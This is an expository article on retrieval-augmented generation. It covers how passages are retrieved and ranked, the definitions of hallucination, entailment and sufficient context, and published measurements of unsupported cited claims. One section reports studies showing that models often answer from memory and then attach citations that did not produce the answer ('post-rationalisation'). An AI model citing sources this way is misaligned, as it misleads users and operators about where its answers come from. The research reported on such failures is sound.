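# Whether retrieved documents support a model's answer, and what filtering for support does to hallucination

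## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what counts as a hallucination

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. Organisations use RAG to answer questions about manuals, legal texts, patient records and financial reports. Without it, a language model has only its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can recall from training. This excludes private documents and anything newer than the training data. RAG gives the model access to both without retraining, and readers can check the answer against the retrieved text.

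The search finds text that resembles the question, but that text may not contain the answer. The model often answers anyway, and some of what it writes then has no basis in the documents. Researchers call this hallucination, although they also use the word for statements that are simply false. A good deal of research on RAG is now about how to measure whether documents support an answer, and whether removing documents that do not support an answer makes the model's answers more reliable.

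### From documents to a cited answer

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, give the example of a user who asks a financial RAG system by what percentage a company's revenue increased from 2023 to 2024.

Before anyone asks a question, a program converts the company's reports to plain text and cuts the text into *passages* (engineers say "chunks"), usually of a few hundred words each. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests 300 to 500 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 10–15%. The default in OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* is 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, so nearly all the text appears in two passages. Passages overlap because a cut can separate a revenue figure from its year, and the figure without the year is of little use for this question.

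An *embedding model* then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the *retriever*, the part of the system that finds and ranks passages, compares the two by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a passage. The value is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Searching by comparing vectors is called *semantic search*, and it can match a question to a passage that shares no words with it. Keyword search matches the words themselves. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word of the question that occurs in the passage. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and passages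 lose points for length. Keyword search is better with names and part numbers. Many systems run both and merge the results.

Often a *reranker* then reorders the best candidates. It is a slower model that takes the question and one passage together and scores the pair, so it can only work through a shortlist. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends reranking the top hundred passages and sending six to twelve of them on. The number that goes through is known as *k*. In the revenue example k is 3, and the top three passages contain these facts:

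- revenue was $8 million in 2023
- revenue was $10 million in 2024
- the company has its headquarters in Zurich

The program pastes the three passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the context alone. The *generator*, the language model, writes that revenue increased by 25%. The arithmetic is (10 − 8) / 8 = 0.25. But nothing in the pipeline enforces the instruction. The model still has its parametric knowledge and can add a fact from it to the same sentence, stated just as confidently.

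Citations are the last part of the process. Anthropic's *Citations*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes one way to produce them. The software splits plain-text documents into sentences, and the answer comes back in blocks, each of which can carry a list of pointers to the exact sentences it is based on. A good citation for the 25% would point to both revenue figures. Anthropic guaranteed in an earlier version of the page that the pointers are valid, meaning that they lead to a real place in the documents. Validity is weaker than support, since a pointer from the 25% to the sentence about Zurich would also be valid.

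The revenue question is a *multi-hop question*, one whose answer needs facts from two or more passages. It is easy because its wording leads the retriever to both figures at once. "In which city is the company's auditor based?" is harder if the reports only name the auditor and another document has the address, because the system needs the name before it can write a good query for the address. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes how pipelines that search once fail on questions of this kind. In the newer "agentic" systems, the model can search several times and write each query based on what the last search returned. Each search still ranks passages as described above.

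### Why a search returns passages even when there is no answer

Semantic search is usually a *k-nearest-neighbour* search, in which the retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question and takes the first k, even if none of them are relevant. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, warns developers in *Build approximate kNN search queries* that the search always tries to return k neighbours, including ones far from the query. It returns fewer only if the collection is too small or someone has set a cut-off.

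In an example from OpenAI's guide, the question "When did we go to the moon?" has a similarity of 65% to a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969, 43% to one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon, and 28% to one about eating a delicious moon cake. If the collection held only the last two, a search with k = 2 would return both, with the Armstrong sentence first, and neither contains a date. The output would have the same form as that of a successful search. Keyword matching does no better here. Ranked by the share of words in common with the question, the moon cake sentence comes first of the three and the sentence with the date comes last, at 0%.

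The obvious remedy is a minimum score. Elastic and OpenAI both offer one, but OpenAI sets it to 0 by default in the file-search tool of its Assistants interface. A cut-off at 40% would remove the moon cake result and keep the Armstrong sentence, which is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question.

The cut-off is also hard to choose. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look for information, follows one query about the acceleration and weight of a Maserati MC12. The search returns three passages with a cut-off of 0.60 and one with a cut-off of 0.65. At 0.70 it returns none, because the best passage, which is about the car's acceleration, scores 0.697. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) describes a general limit of similarity that underlies both difficulties. Similarity is a ranking signal computed from representations of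 the texts, and it does not necessarily show whether a document contains the evidence someone is looking for.

### Two senses of "hallucination"

A text *entails* a statement if a careful reader of the text would conclude that the statement is true. The retrieved passages *support* a claim if together they entail it. For example, the two revenue figures together entail a 25% increase, though neither does alone. An *unsupported claim* is one the passages do not entail, either because they contradict it or because they do not establish whether it is true.

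Whether the passages support a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose the company moved from Zurich to Basel last month, opened in 1998, and had revenue of $7 million in 2022. The three passages contain none of this. The generator could then write four kinds of claim.

| Claim in the answer | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose by 25% from 2023 to 2024 | Yes | Yes |
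| The company has its headquarters in Zurich | Yes | No, it has moved |
| The company opened in 1998 | No | Yes |
| Revenue in 2022 was $9 million | No | No |

Defining "hallucination" as an unsupported claim includes the last two rows, while defining it as a false claim includes the second and fourth. The problems also need different fixes. The Zurich claim comes from an error in the document collection, so comparing the answer with the passages can't expose it. The 1998 claim probably comes from the model's parametric knowledge. It might be useful to the user, but neither the user nor the system can distinguish it from the wrong figure for 2022 using the passages alone.

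Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the history of both senses of the word. Machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, whether or not it was true. As people began to use language models without any source document, "hallucination" came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both senses, under the names *faithfulness hallucination* (the output departs from the text provided) and *factuality hallucination* (it contradicts the real world). Other works merge them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, count a response as hallucinated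 if it is factually incorrect, if the retrieved references do not support it, or if it misses what the user asked.

The choice of definition decides how annotators label real answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces a case in which an annotator labelled an answer about making sesame milk a hallucination because the passages did not directly give the method, while noting that the answer "might be correct". The labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which apply to questions with a reference answer, do not count a detail as a hallucination merely because it is absent from the reference. The detail has to contradict the reference or the rest of the answer, or be false in some specific, checkable respect. Under rules like these, the sesame milk answer would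 not be labelled a hallucination unless someone showed that the method was wrong. A report that some technique cut hallucinations by 40% therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the annotators followed.

Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state what they take as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false by that standard, and label it "unknown" if the standard doesn't settle it. This makes the assumptions visible, but it is awkward for RAG. If the passages are the standard, the invented revenue figure for 2022 is "unknown" and doesn't count as a hallucination. The term "unsupported claim" covers that case, and a system can test for unsupported claims using only the passages and the answer.

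One common tool for the test is a *natural language inference (NLI) model*, a classifier that takes in two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. Here the premise is the retrieved passages and the hypothesis is one claim from the answer. The classifier labels whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it, usually with a probability for each option. With the revenue passages as the premise, the correct label is entailment for "revenue rose in 2024", contradiction for "revenue fell in 2024", and neutral for "the company opened in 1998". The last two claims are both unsupported. The label depends only on how the two texts relate, so the correct label for the outdated Zurich claim is entailment.

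### Abstention, coverage and risk

A system that lacks support for an answer can decline to give one, which is called *abstention*. The generator may write that the documents do not contain the answer, or a separate step may stop the answer from reaching the user. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends that a model with weak evidence abstain or ask the user a follow-up question.

A system that abstains on every question never makes an unsupported claim, so coverage and risk should be reported together. *Coverage* is the fraction of questions the system answers, and *risk* is the fraction of those answers that are bad.

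Suppose a system answers eight of ten questions, abstains on the other two, and gets two of the eight wrong. Coverage is 8/10, or 80%, and risk is 2/8, or 25%. The operator then adds a check that withholds four of the eight answers. If those four include both wrong ones, coverage drops to 40% and risk to zero, though two correct answers are also withheld. The check is worth having only if it catches wrong answers more often than chance would. If it picks its four at random, coverage still drops to 40%, but on average one of the remaining four answers is wrong, so risk stays at 25%.

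"Bad" can mean wrong or unsupported, and the risk for the same answers depends on which meaning is used. If three of the original eight answers contain an unsupported claim, the risk of an unsupported answer is 3/8, or 37.5%. The model should abstain when the collection has no answer to a question, even though this lowers coverage.

### Where a system can act on support

Zhao and colleagues group the remedies by the part of the pipeline they act on: the query, the retrieved references, the prompt or the finished response. Judgements about support mostly apply to the references, before the model writes, or to the finished response.

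Before generating an answer, a system can check whether the retrieved passages together contain enough information to answer the question, a property known as *sufficient context*. If the search had missed the 2024 figure, the context would be insufficient, and the system could search again or abstain. The system can also use a *support filter* to drop passages that do not help. Here, it could drop the Zurich passage without losing anything the answer needs. But a filter that judges each passage separately by whether it answers the question might drop both revenue figures, since neither is enough alone.

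After the model generates an answer, the system can split it into claims and compare each one with the passages, for instance with an NLI model. If too much of the answer fails, the system can withhold all of it, which lowers coverage, or it can delete only the claims that fail. Suppose the answer is "Revenue rose by 25%, and the company opened in 1998." Both claims are true, but the passages support only the first. Deleting the second doesn't lower coverage, because the question still counts as answered, but the user loses a true fact.

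## Relevant documents and supporting documents

A passage can be about the right subject and still be of no help in answering a question. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, illustrate this with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" Their example has three short passages, which contain these facts:

- Bong Joon-ho directed the film *Parasite*
- Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969
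- *Parasite* won an award in 2019

The director passage and the birth-year passage together give the answer, 1969. The award passage doesn't help answer the question, but a retriever might still rank it above the birth-year passage because, unlike that passage, it mentions the film named in the question.

### Relevance, answer strings and entailment

Much of the data for testing search systems comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations at the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *Data* (2000) gives the working definition behind its judgements: a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the subject would use any information from it, however small a part of the document that is. This is called *topical relevance*. The award passage is topically relevant because a report on *Parasite* and its director could well mention the award.

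Some later TREC judgements use more than two grades. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a scale from 0 to 3 for passages. A passage gets a 3 if it is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer; a 2 if it has some answer, perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material; a 1 if it "seems related to the query but does not answer it"; and a 0 if it is irrelevant. The award passage would get a 1, so retrieving it counts as a success only if the evaluator treats a 1 as relevant.

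A simple way to exclude the award passage is to require the *answer string*, here "1969", to appear in the text. But a passage can contain the string without supporting the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One of the documents is about Berlin's night-life and contains the word "Berlin" but no information about capitals.

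Passages can also support an answer without containing it, as when revenue figures for two years support an increase of 25%. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the string test, which checks whether a text contains the reference answer, with human labels on 115 deliberately difficult pairs of question and retrieved text. About 13% of the texts that contained the reference answer did not have enough information to answer the question. Of the texts that did have enough, 24% did not contain the reference answer.

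Entailment rules out the night-life document, because a careful reader would not conclude from it that Berlin is the capital. However, entailment relates a text to a particular claim, and that claim may not answer the question. The director passage entails "Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*", but a system that gave this fully supported sentence as its answer would not tell the user the birth year. The user needs passages that are *sufficient* to answer the question.

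### Attribution and sufficient context

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns entailment into a test people can apply to generated text. The test is for a property called *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a set of source texts P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

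The statement first has to make sense on its own. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the annotator evaluates the full meaning in context, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph saying that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album came out in November 1968 supports this, although the reader has to subtract the years and check that his birthday had passed.

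Whether a document supports a claim can also depend on when someone reads it. The same paragraph gives the date of Harrison's death as 29 November 2001, which supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" for a reader in 2021 but not for a reader in 2010.

Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly, without assumptions beyond the text, but some cases remain difficult. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement refers to the cinema versions. Five annotators judged each item in the study because careful readers could disagree about whether a source supports a statement in cases like this.

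Joren and colleagues built on AIS to define *sufficient context*, but they start from the question. Let Q be the question, C the retrieved context and A a given answer. The two tests are:

- **Entailment:** does C establish that the answer to Q is A?
- **Sufficiency:** is there any answer A′ that is plausible for Q, given the information in C?

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question. For example, if the question is about someone's birthplace, A′ has to be a location. A person or program can judge sufficiency without having an answer in advance, but the entailment test needs one.

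If C entails A, then C is sufficient, because A itself can serve as A′. But C can be sufficient without entailing A. The director and birth-year passages are sufficient for the *Parasite* question, even though they contradict the answer "1970". Sufficient text may also fail to entail a benchmark's reference answer, for example when two people share a name and the text describes one while the reference answer is about the other.

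Knowing whether the context was sufficient helps locate the source of an error. If the context was sufficient and the model still answered wrongly, better retrieval may not help. If the context was insufficient, the retriever may have missed a passage with the needed information, or the collection may not contain one.

### Missing links and ambiguous names

The definition needs some interpretation when an answer depends on several facts or when a name could refer to more than one thing. Joren and colleagues give an example of each.

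Suppose the question is where Bob was born, and the context contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York. This is insufficient because Bob may have been born elsewhere. The context would be sufficient if it also established that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Readers may combine facts from the context, but they may not supply a missing connection. The added facts are enough to answer the question, so the mother's birthplace is irrelevant even though it looked useful.

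The question "What sport does Mia play?" is ambiguous when the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it distinguishes the two people and has an answer for each. A good reply would give both answers. A reply of just "basketball" would be hard to defend under the AIS test, since it does not specify which Mia it is about. The context is therefore sufficient even though it does not clearly entail either one-word answer.

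The ambiguity can also be in the context. Suppose a user asks which country Ali lives in, and the retrieved text says only that Ali lives in Paris. Joren and colleagues count this context as insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, France, or in Paris, Texas. Unlike the text about the two Mias, this text doesn't distinguish between the possibilities. It becomes sufficient if it also mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because no train runs from Texas to France.

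The Paris example shows that the formal definition is incomplete. "France" is a plausible answer given that Ali lives in Paris. Joren and colleagues exclude this case by adding that the context must allow a *definitive* answer, and that incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient. But the train journey doesn't prove the answer, because Ali could live in Texas and be on holiday in France. They write only that France is "almost certain".

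Sufficiency depends on how much certainty the annotator requires. It also depends on how much general knowledge the reader may use, because the train sentence helps only someone who knows where Marseille is. AIS depends on these too, although its definition makes the threshold explicit with the phrase "a chosen level of confidence". Two groups of careful annotators may therefore label sufficiency differently.

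### Why support belongs to a set of passages

Chen and colleagues make three changes to the *Parasite* example. Each turns a sufficient set of passages into an insufficient one.

| Change | Question | Passages | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | When was the director born? | Director, birth year | Yes: 1969 |
| Delete a passage | When was the director born? | Director | No birth year |
| Swap a passage | When was the director born? | Director, award | No birth year |
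| Change the question | Where was the director born? | Director, birth year | No birthplace |

Deleting the birth-year passage also makes the set smaller, so a program could detect the change by counting passages. Swapping it for the award passage keeps the number at two. Both passages are then relevant, and one even contains a year, though the wrong one. Replacing "when" with "where" in the question leaves the passages unchanged, and they become insufficient only because the user wants different information.

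From examples like these, Chen and colleagues derive three ways in which evidence can fall short:

- **Part of the question is not covered.** With only the director passage, the system can identify the director but not the year of birth.
- **The passages are on topic but hold no answer.** When the user asks where Bong was born, the passages are about the right person and contain no place.
- **The facts are spread over several passages.** The director passage and the birth-year passage are each insufficient alone, but sufficient together.

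The categories overlap. Spread-out facts also differ in kind from the other two, because the complete set of passages is sufficient even though no single passage is. They cause problems when the retriever finds only some of the passages, or when a program judges each passage separately.

A set of passages can also be insufficient because its passages conflict. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) classifies a question, an answer and a set of passages together as *supported*, *refuted* or *insufficient*. The answer is supported if the passages entail its central content, and refuted if they contradict one of its central claims. The insufficient class includes missing or partial evidence, passages that lack the required relation, and unresolved conflicts within the set.

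Suppose the search adds a passage that gives Bong's birth year as 1970. The original two passages by themselves still entail 1969, but a careful reader of all three would not conclude 1969 without a reason to trust one source over the other. Adding a passage can therefore remove support, just as adding the train journey in the Paris example can create it.

Qiu and colleagues criticise the common shortcut of scoring each passage separately and then taking the highest or average score. Suppose the answer is "The director of *Parasite* was born in 1969" and the retriever has missed the passage naming the director. The passage giving Bong Joon-ho's birth year looks like strong support and may get a high score. Taking the highest score then hides that no retrieved passage connects Bong to the film.

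Averaging, by contrast, can hide a strong contradiction in a single passage. Suppose one of five passages clearly contradicts the answer and gets a contradiction score of 0.95, while the other four are neutral and get 0.02 each. The average is (0.95 + 4 × 0.02) / 5, or about 0.21, which looks like weak evidence against the answer.

Judging passages separately is still convenient, since retrievers rank passages and filters drop them one at a time. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) calls a passage answer-supporting if it contributes directly to the answer, rather than merely being on the same topic. A language model grades each passage from 0 to 3. A 0 means no supporting evidence, a 1 means partial or insufficient evidence, and only a 2 or 3 meets the criterion. The scale separates the award passage from a passage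 with a complete answer. But the director passage and the birth-year passage could each get a 1, and a filter requiring at least a 2 would drop both, like the two revenue figures earlier.

Defining support in terms of sets of passages avoids this. A passage supports an answer if it belongs to some minimal set of passages that entails the answer, meaning a set that no longer entails it if any member is removed. The director passage and the birth-year passage form such a set, and the award passage belongs to none. However, ten passages have 1,023 non-empty combinations, so a system that tested all of them would need far more judgements than one that scored each passage separately.

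### Support from a false source

None of these tests checks whether the passages are true. A set can therefore be sufficient and still support a wrong answer, as in the example of the company's outdated Zurich headquarters. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately because they want a system to be able to judge sufficiency while it is answering a user, when it has no correct answer to compare with. They also want their findings to hold when a benchmark's reference answers contain errors.

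Rashkin and colleagues likewise avoid judging whether statements are factually true. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to separate measures. A wrong answer can therefore have a correct citation if the cited document contains the error, as Wallat and colleagues point out.

Whether the passages are true depends on who chose the documents and how well they are maintained. How a model responds to false or conflicting documents is a separate, empirical question.

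### Citations attached after the answer

Readers usually assume that a cited passage supports the model's statement and that the model took the statement from the passage. The second assumption can be wrong even when the first is right. In the example about Germany, the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The output would be the same whether the model read the answer there or recalled it from training and then attached a matching document.

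Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from memory and then attaches a citation. They call a citation *faithful* only if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and helped cause the model to produce it. A post-rationalised citation can meet the first two conditions but not the third. It can also be wrong, as when the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin".

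Whether a model took its answer from a document or from memory may not matter much to someone checking a single claim. A passage that entails the claim is just as good a reason to believe it either way. The source matters more to an operator who corrects a document and expects the system's answers to change, because an answer from memory may stay the same.

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to another passage should not change it as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage, and ran the model again.

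When Wallat and colleagues added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. They conclude that post-rationalisation is common. But the 57% is how often the model cited a passage after the phrase was added in one arrangement of the test, not an estimate of how many citations in ordinary use are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues also assume that the added text doesn't change how the model works out its answer, which they acknowledge they did not verify.

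The experiment also lacked a control showing how often the model would cite the same passages without the added phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added this control when repeating the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 100% without the phrase, because the passages were chosen for having a citation, and 79–90% with it. Without this control, it is unclear how much of Wallat and colleagues' 55% the added phrase caused.

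For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by definition. Adding the phrase led the model to cite these passages for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. These rates are far below 57%, but the experiments differ in model, citation format and scoring rule, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

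In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, adding four words to an unrelated document changed which document the model cited. The model first answered correctly that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had nothing to do with him. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

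Khan and Bhuyan also give a more charitable interpretation. The altered passage does contain the claim's words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits. It seems weak in the Ledger case, where the added words are only a fragment and the supporting article was available.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. They took a value, often a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

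Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of those claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. But the share from memory depends on the size of the change to the passage. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model that normally uses a passage may reject it when the date becomes absurd, and the test would count the resulting claim as coming from memory.

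Abbas and colleagues argue that no check of support can detect when a model answers from memory, because the passage it cites does entail the claim. This is true of unaltered passages that contain the remembered fact, but their experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears. NLI models did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from claims taken from the passages. However, they were tested on altered passages, from which the remembered value had been removed, so an accurate NLI model should have classified the remembered claims as unsupported. The result is therefore partly due to the NLI models' failure to detect a changed number.

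van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran it on short questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*, and measured how this changed the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

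The question is identical in both runs, but replacing the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer itself were not among those that had the largest effects. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a document depends heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that this process can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. They traced it in one model using short questions built on a single template, so it may not fully explain citations in longer answers.

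## How often retrieved or cited documents fail to support the answer

Researchers have measured how often support fails at three levels. A single passage fails if it doesn't contribute to an answer, the whole set of passages retrieved for a question fails if it doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, and a claim in a finished answer fails if the cited documents don't support it. Failure rates at different levels can't be compared directly. For example, a question may have sufficient context even though most of its passages fail.

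### Relevant passages that do not support an answer

In August 2026, Ghosh and colleagues regraded passages that earlier assessors had judged relevant in standard test collections. Gemma3-27B split each passage into self-contained claims. GPT-4.1 then compared the claims with the question and graded how well the passage supported an answer, using the team's 0–3 scale. A grade of 2 or 3 counts as a pass.

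The grader passed 63.4% of the relevant passages in SciFact, a collection for checking scientific claims. It passed 43.4% in TREC-COVID, which is about the coronavirus pandemic, and only 18.6% in the medical collection NFCorpus. These shares are probably too low, since human annotators found the grader too strict. However, they leave out the irrelevant passages that a real search also returns.

Developers use relevance judgements to choose between retrievers, so Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the stricter criterion would change the choice. They scored the results of 10 or 11 retrieval systems on each of five collections twice, the second time treating the rejected passages as irrelevant. The top-ranked system changed on four of the five collections. On TREC-COVID, 14 of the 45 pairs of systems reversed order.

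But deleting relevance judgements at random would also reorder the systems. To compare, Ghosh and colleagues removed the same number of relevant passages per question at random, and repeated this 100,000 times. On TREC-COVID, random removal rarely reordered the systems as much as the support criterion did (p = 0.02). On the other four collections, the reordering caused by the support criterion was within the normal range for random removal (p between 0.11 and 0.48). One of these was NFCorpus, which lost 81.4% of its relevant passages.

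The difference comes from how unevenly the systems had benefited from the rejected passages. On TREC-COVID, those passages supplied 47.5% of the original score for the retriever Contriever, but only 13.6% for another retriever, SPLADE-v3. On the other collections, this share differed by at most 7.1 percentage points between any two systems. A collection can therefore contain many relevant passages that support no answer and still rank retrievers in much the same order, as long as all retrievers return such passages about equally often.

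### Questions with insufficient context

Unhelpful passages matter less if the other passages are enough to answer the question. In 2024, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the context was enough to answer questions from three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of the passages | Questions with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Web pages that people chose to support the answers | 22.6% |
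| MuSiQue | Twenty passages supplied with each question | 55.4% |
| HotpotQA, development set | The top five results of a Wikipedia search | About 56% |

The MuSiQue figure is the most surprising, because Joren and colleagues used only the questions that are supposed to be answerable from the supplied passages. These are multi-hop questions, each chaining together two to four simpler ones. They cut the text off at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference, so truncation doesn't explain the result.

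Rater error may explain some of the gap. Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of the 115 test pairs, but none of those pairs came from MuSiQue or HotpotQA. Gemini may be less accurate when it has to connect four facts spread across twenty passages, and if it missed a connection, it would label sufficient context as insufficient.

The share of questions with sufficient context also varies within a benchmark. Joren and colleagues found sufficient context for over 88% of HotpotQA's training questions but only 44% of its development questions. A figure such as 55.4% therefore applies to one set of questions and passages, and is weak evidence of how often retrieval falls short in general.

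### Cited sentences in the TREC evaluations

Neither of these measurements involves a system-written answer. The TREC evaluations have included a RAG track since 2024. In it, research groups submit systems that answer the same questions from the same web passages and cite a source for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) covers 45 submissions and 36 questions from Bing's search logs, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships".

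Assessors at NIST read each sentence with the passage it cited and chose between full, partial and no support. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. On 22 of the questions the assessors worked without seeing its labels, and the 6,742 pairs came out as follows:

| Label | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

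Human judges rated about a third of the cited passages as giving no support, and the model rated less than a fifth that way. Both shares overstate the problem somewhat. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget only allowed for judging the first, so a sentence that needed two passages together for support could not be rated fully supported.

The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of the pairs. This agreement is modest, since they would have agreed on about 34% if both had assigned labels at random in the proportions in the table. On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. The labels may have pointed the assessors to text they would have missed, or the assessors may have deferred to the model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

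Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disagreements to a person who had not taken part before. Among the pairs from the 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the NIST assessor on 31%. Thakur and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person, who also rejected GPT-4o's label about half the time.

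Human labels are an imperfect standard. One sentence stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor chose "no support" even though the passage gave both ages. Thakur and colleagues attribute such mistakes to careless reading, and suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or labeled a passage "partial support" when it only shared the sentence's theme.

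The two kinds of judge agreed much better on how whole systems ranked, with a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found a similar pattern with longer questions and a different model, GPT-OSS 120B. The model ranked systems much as the NIST assessors did, but the scores for individual questions varied more. A model judge is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many of their sentences lack support.

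The scores in both years also depend on how the evaluators treat sentences without a citation. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. *Weighted precision* is the average over the sentences that have a citation, and *weighted recall* is the average over all sentences, with uncited ones counting as 0. Suppose an answer has one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one with no citation:

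- weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
- weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

In 2024 the organisers' baseline, which gave GPT-4o twenty passages, had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.40. This implies that roughly two-fifths of its sentences had no citation. The retrieved passages may well have supported some of those sentences, but a reader would have had to check the passages to find out which.

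### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results, with links to web pages as sources. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and for 64.7% of those worded as questions.

Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages that its overview cited. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, or nearly one in nine:

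- For 7.0% of claims, no cited page contained the information. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale at AXS, a ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a source explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.
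- For 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other.

The unsupported claims were spread over many overviews. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of overviews and fewer than half of the claims in only 2.7%.

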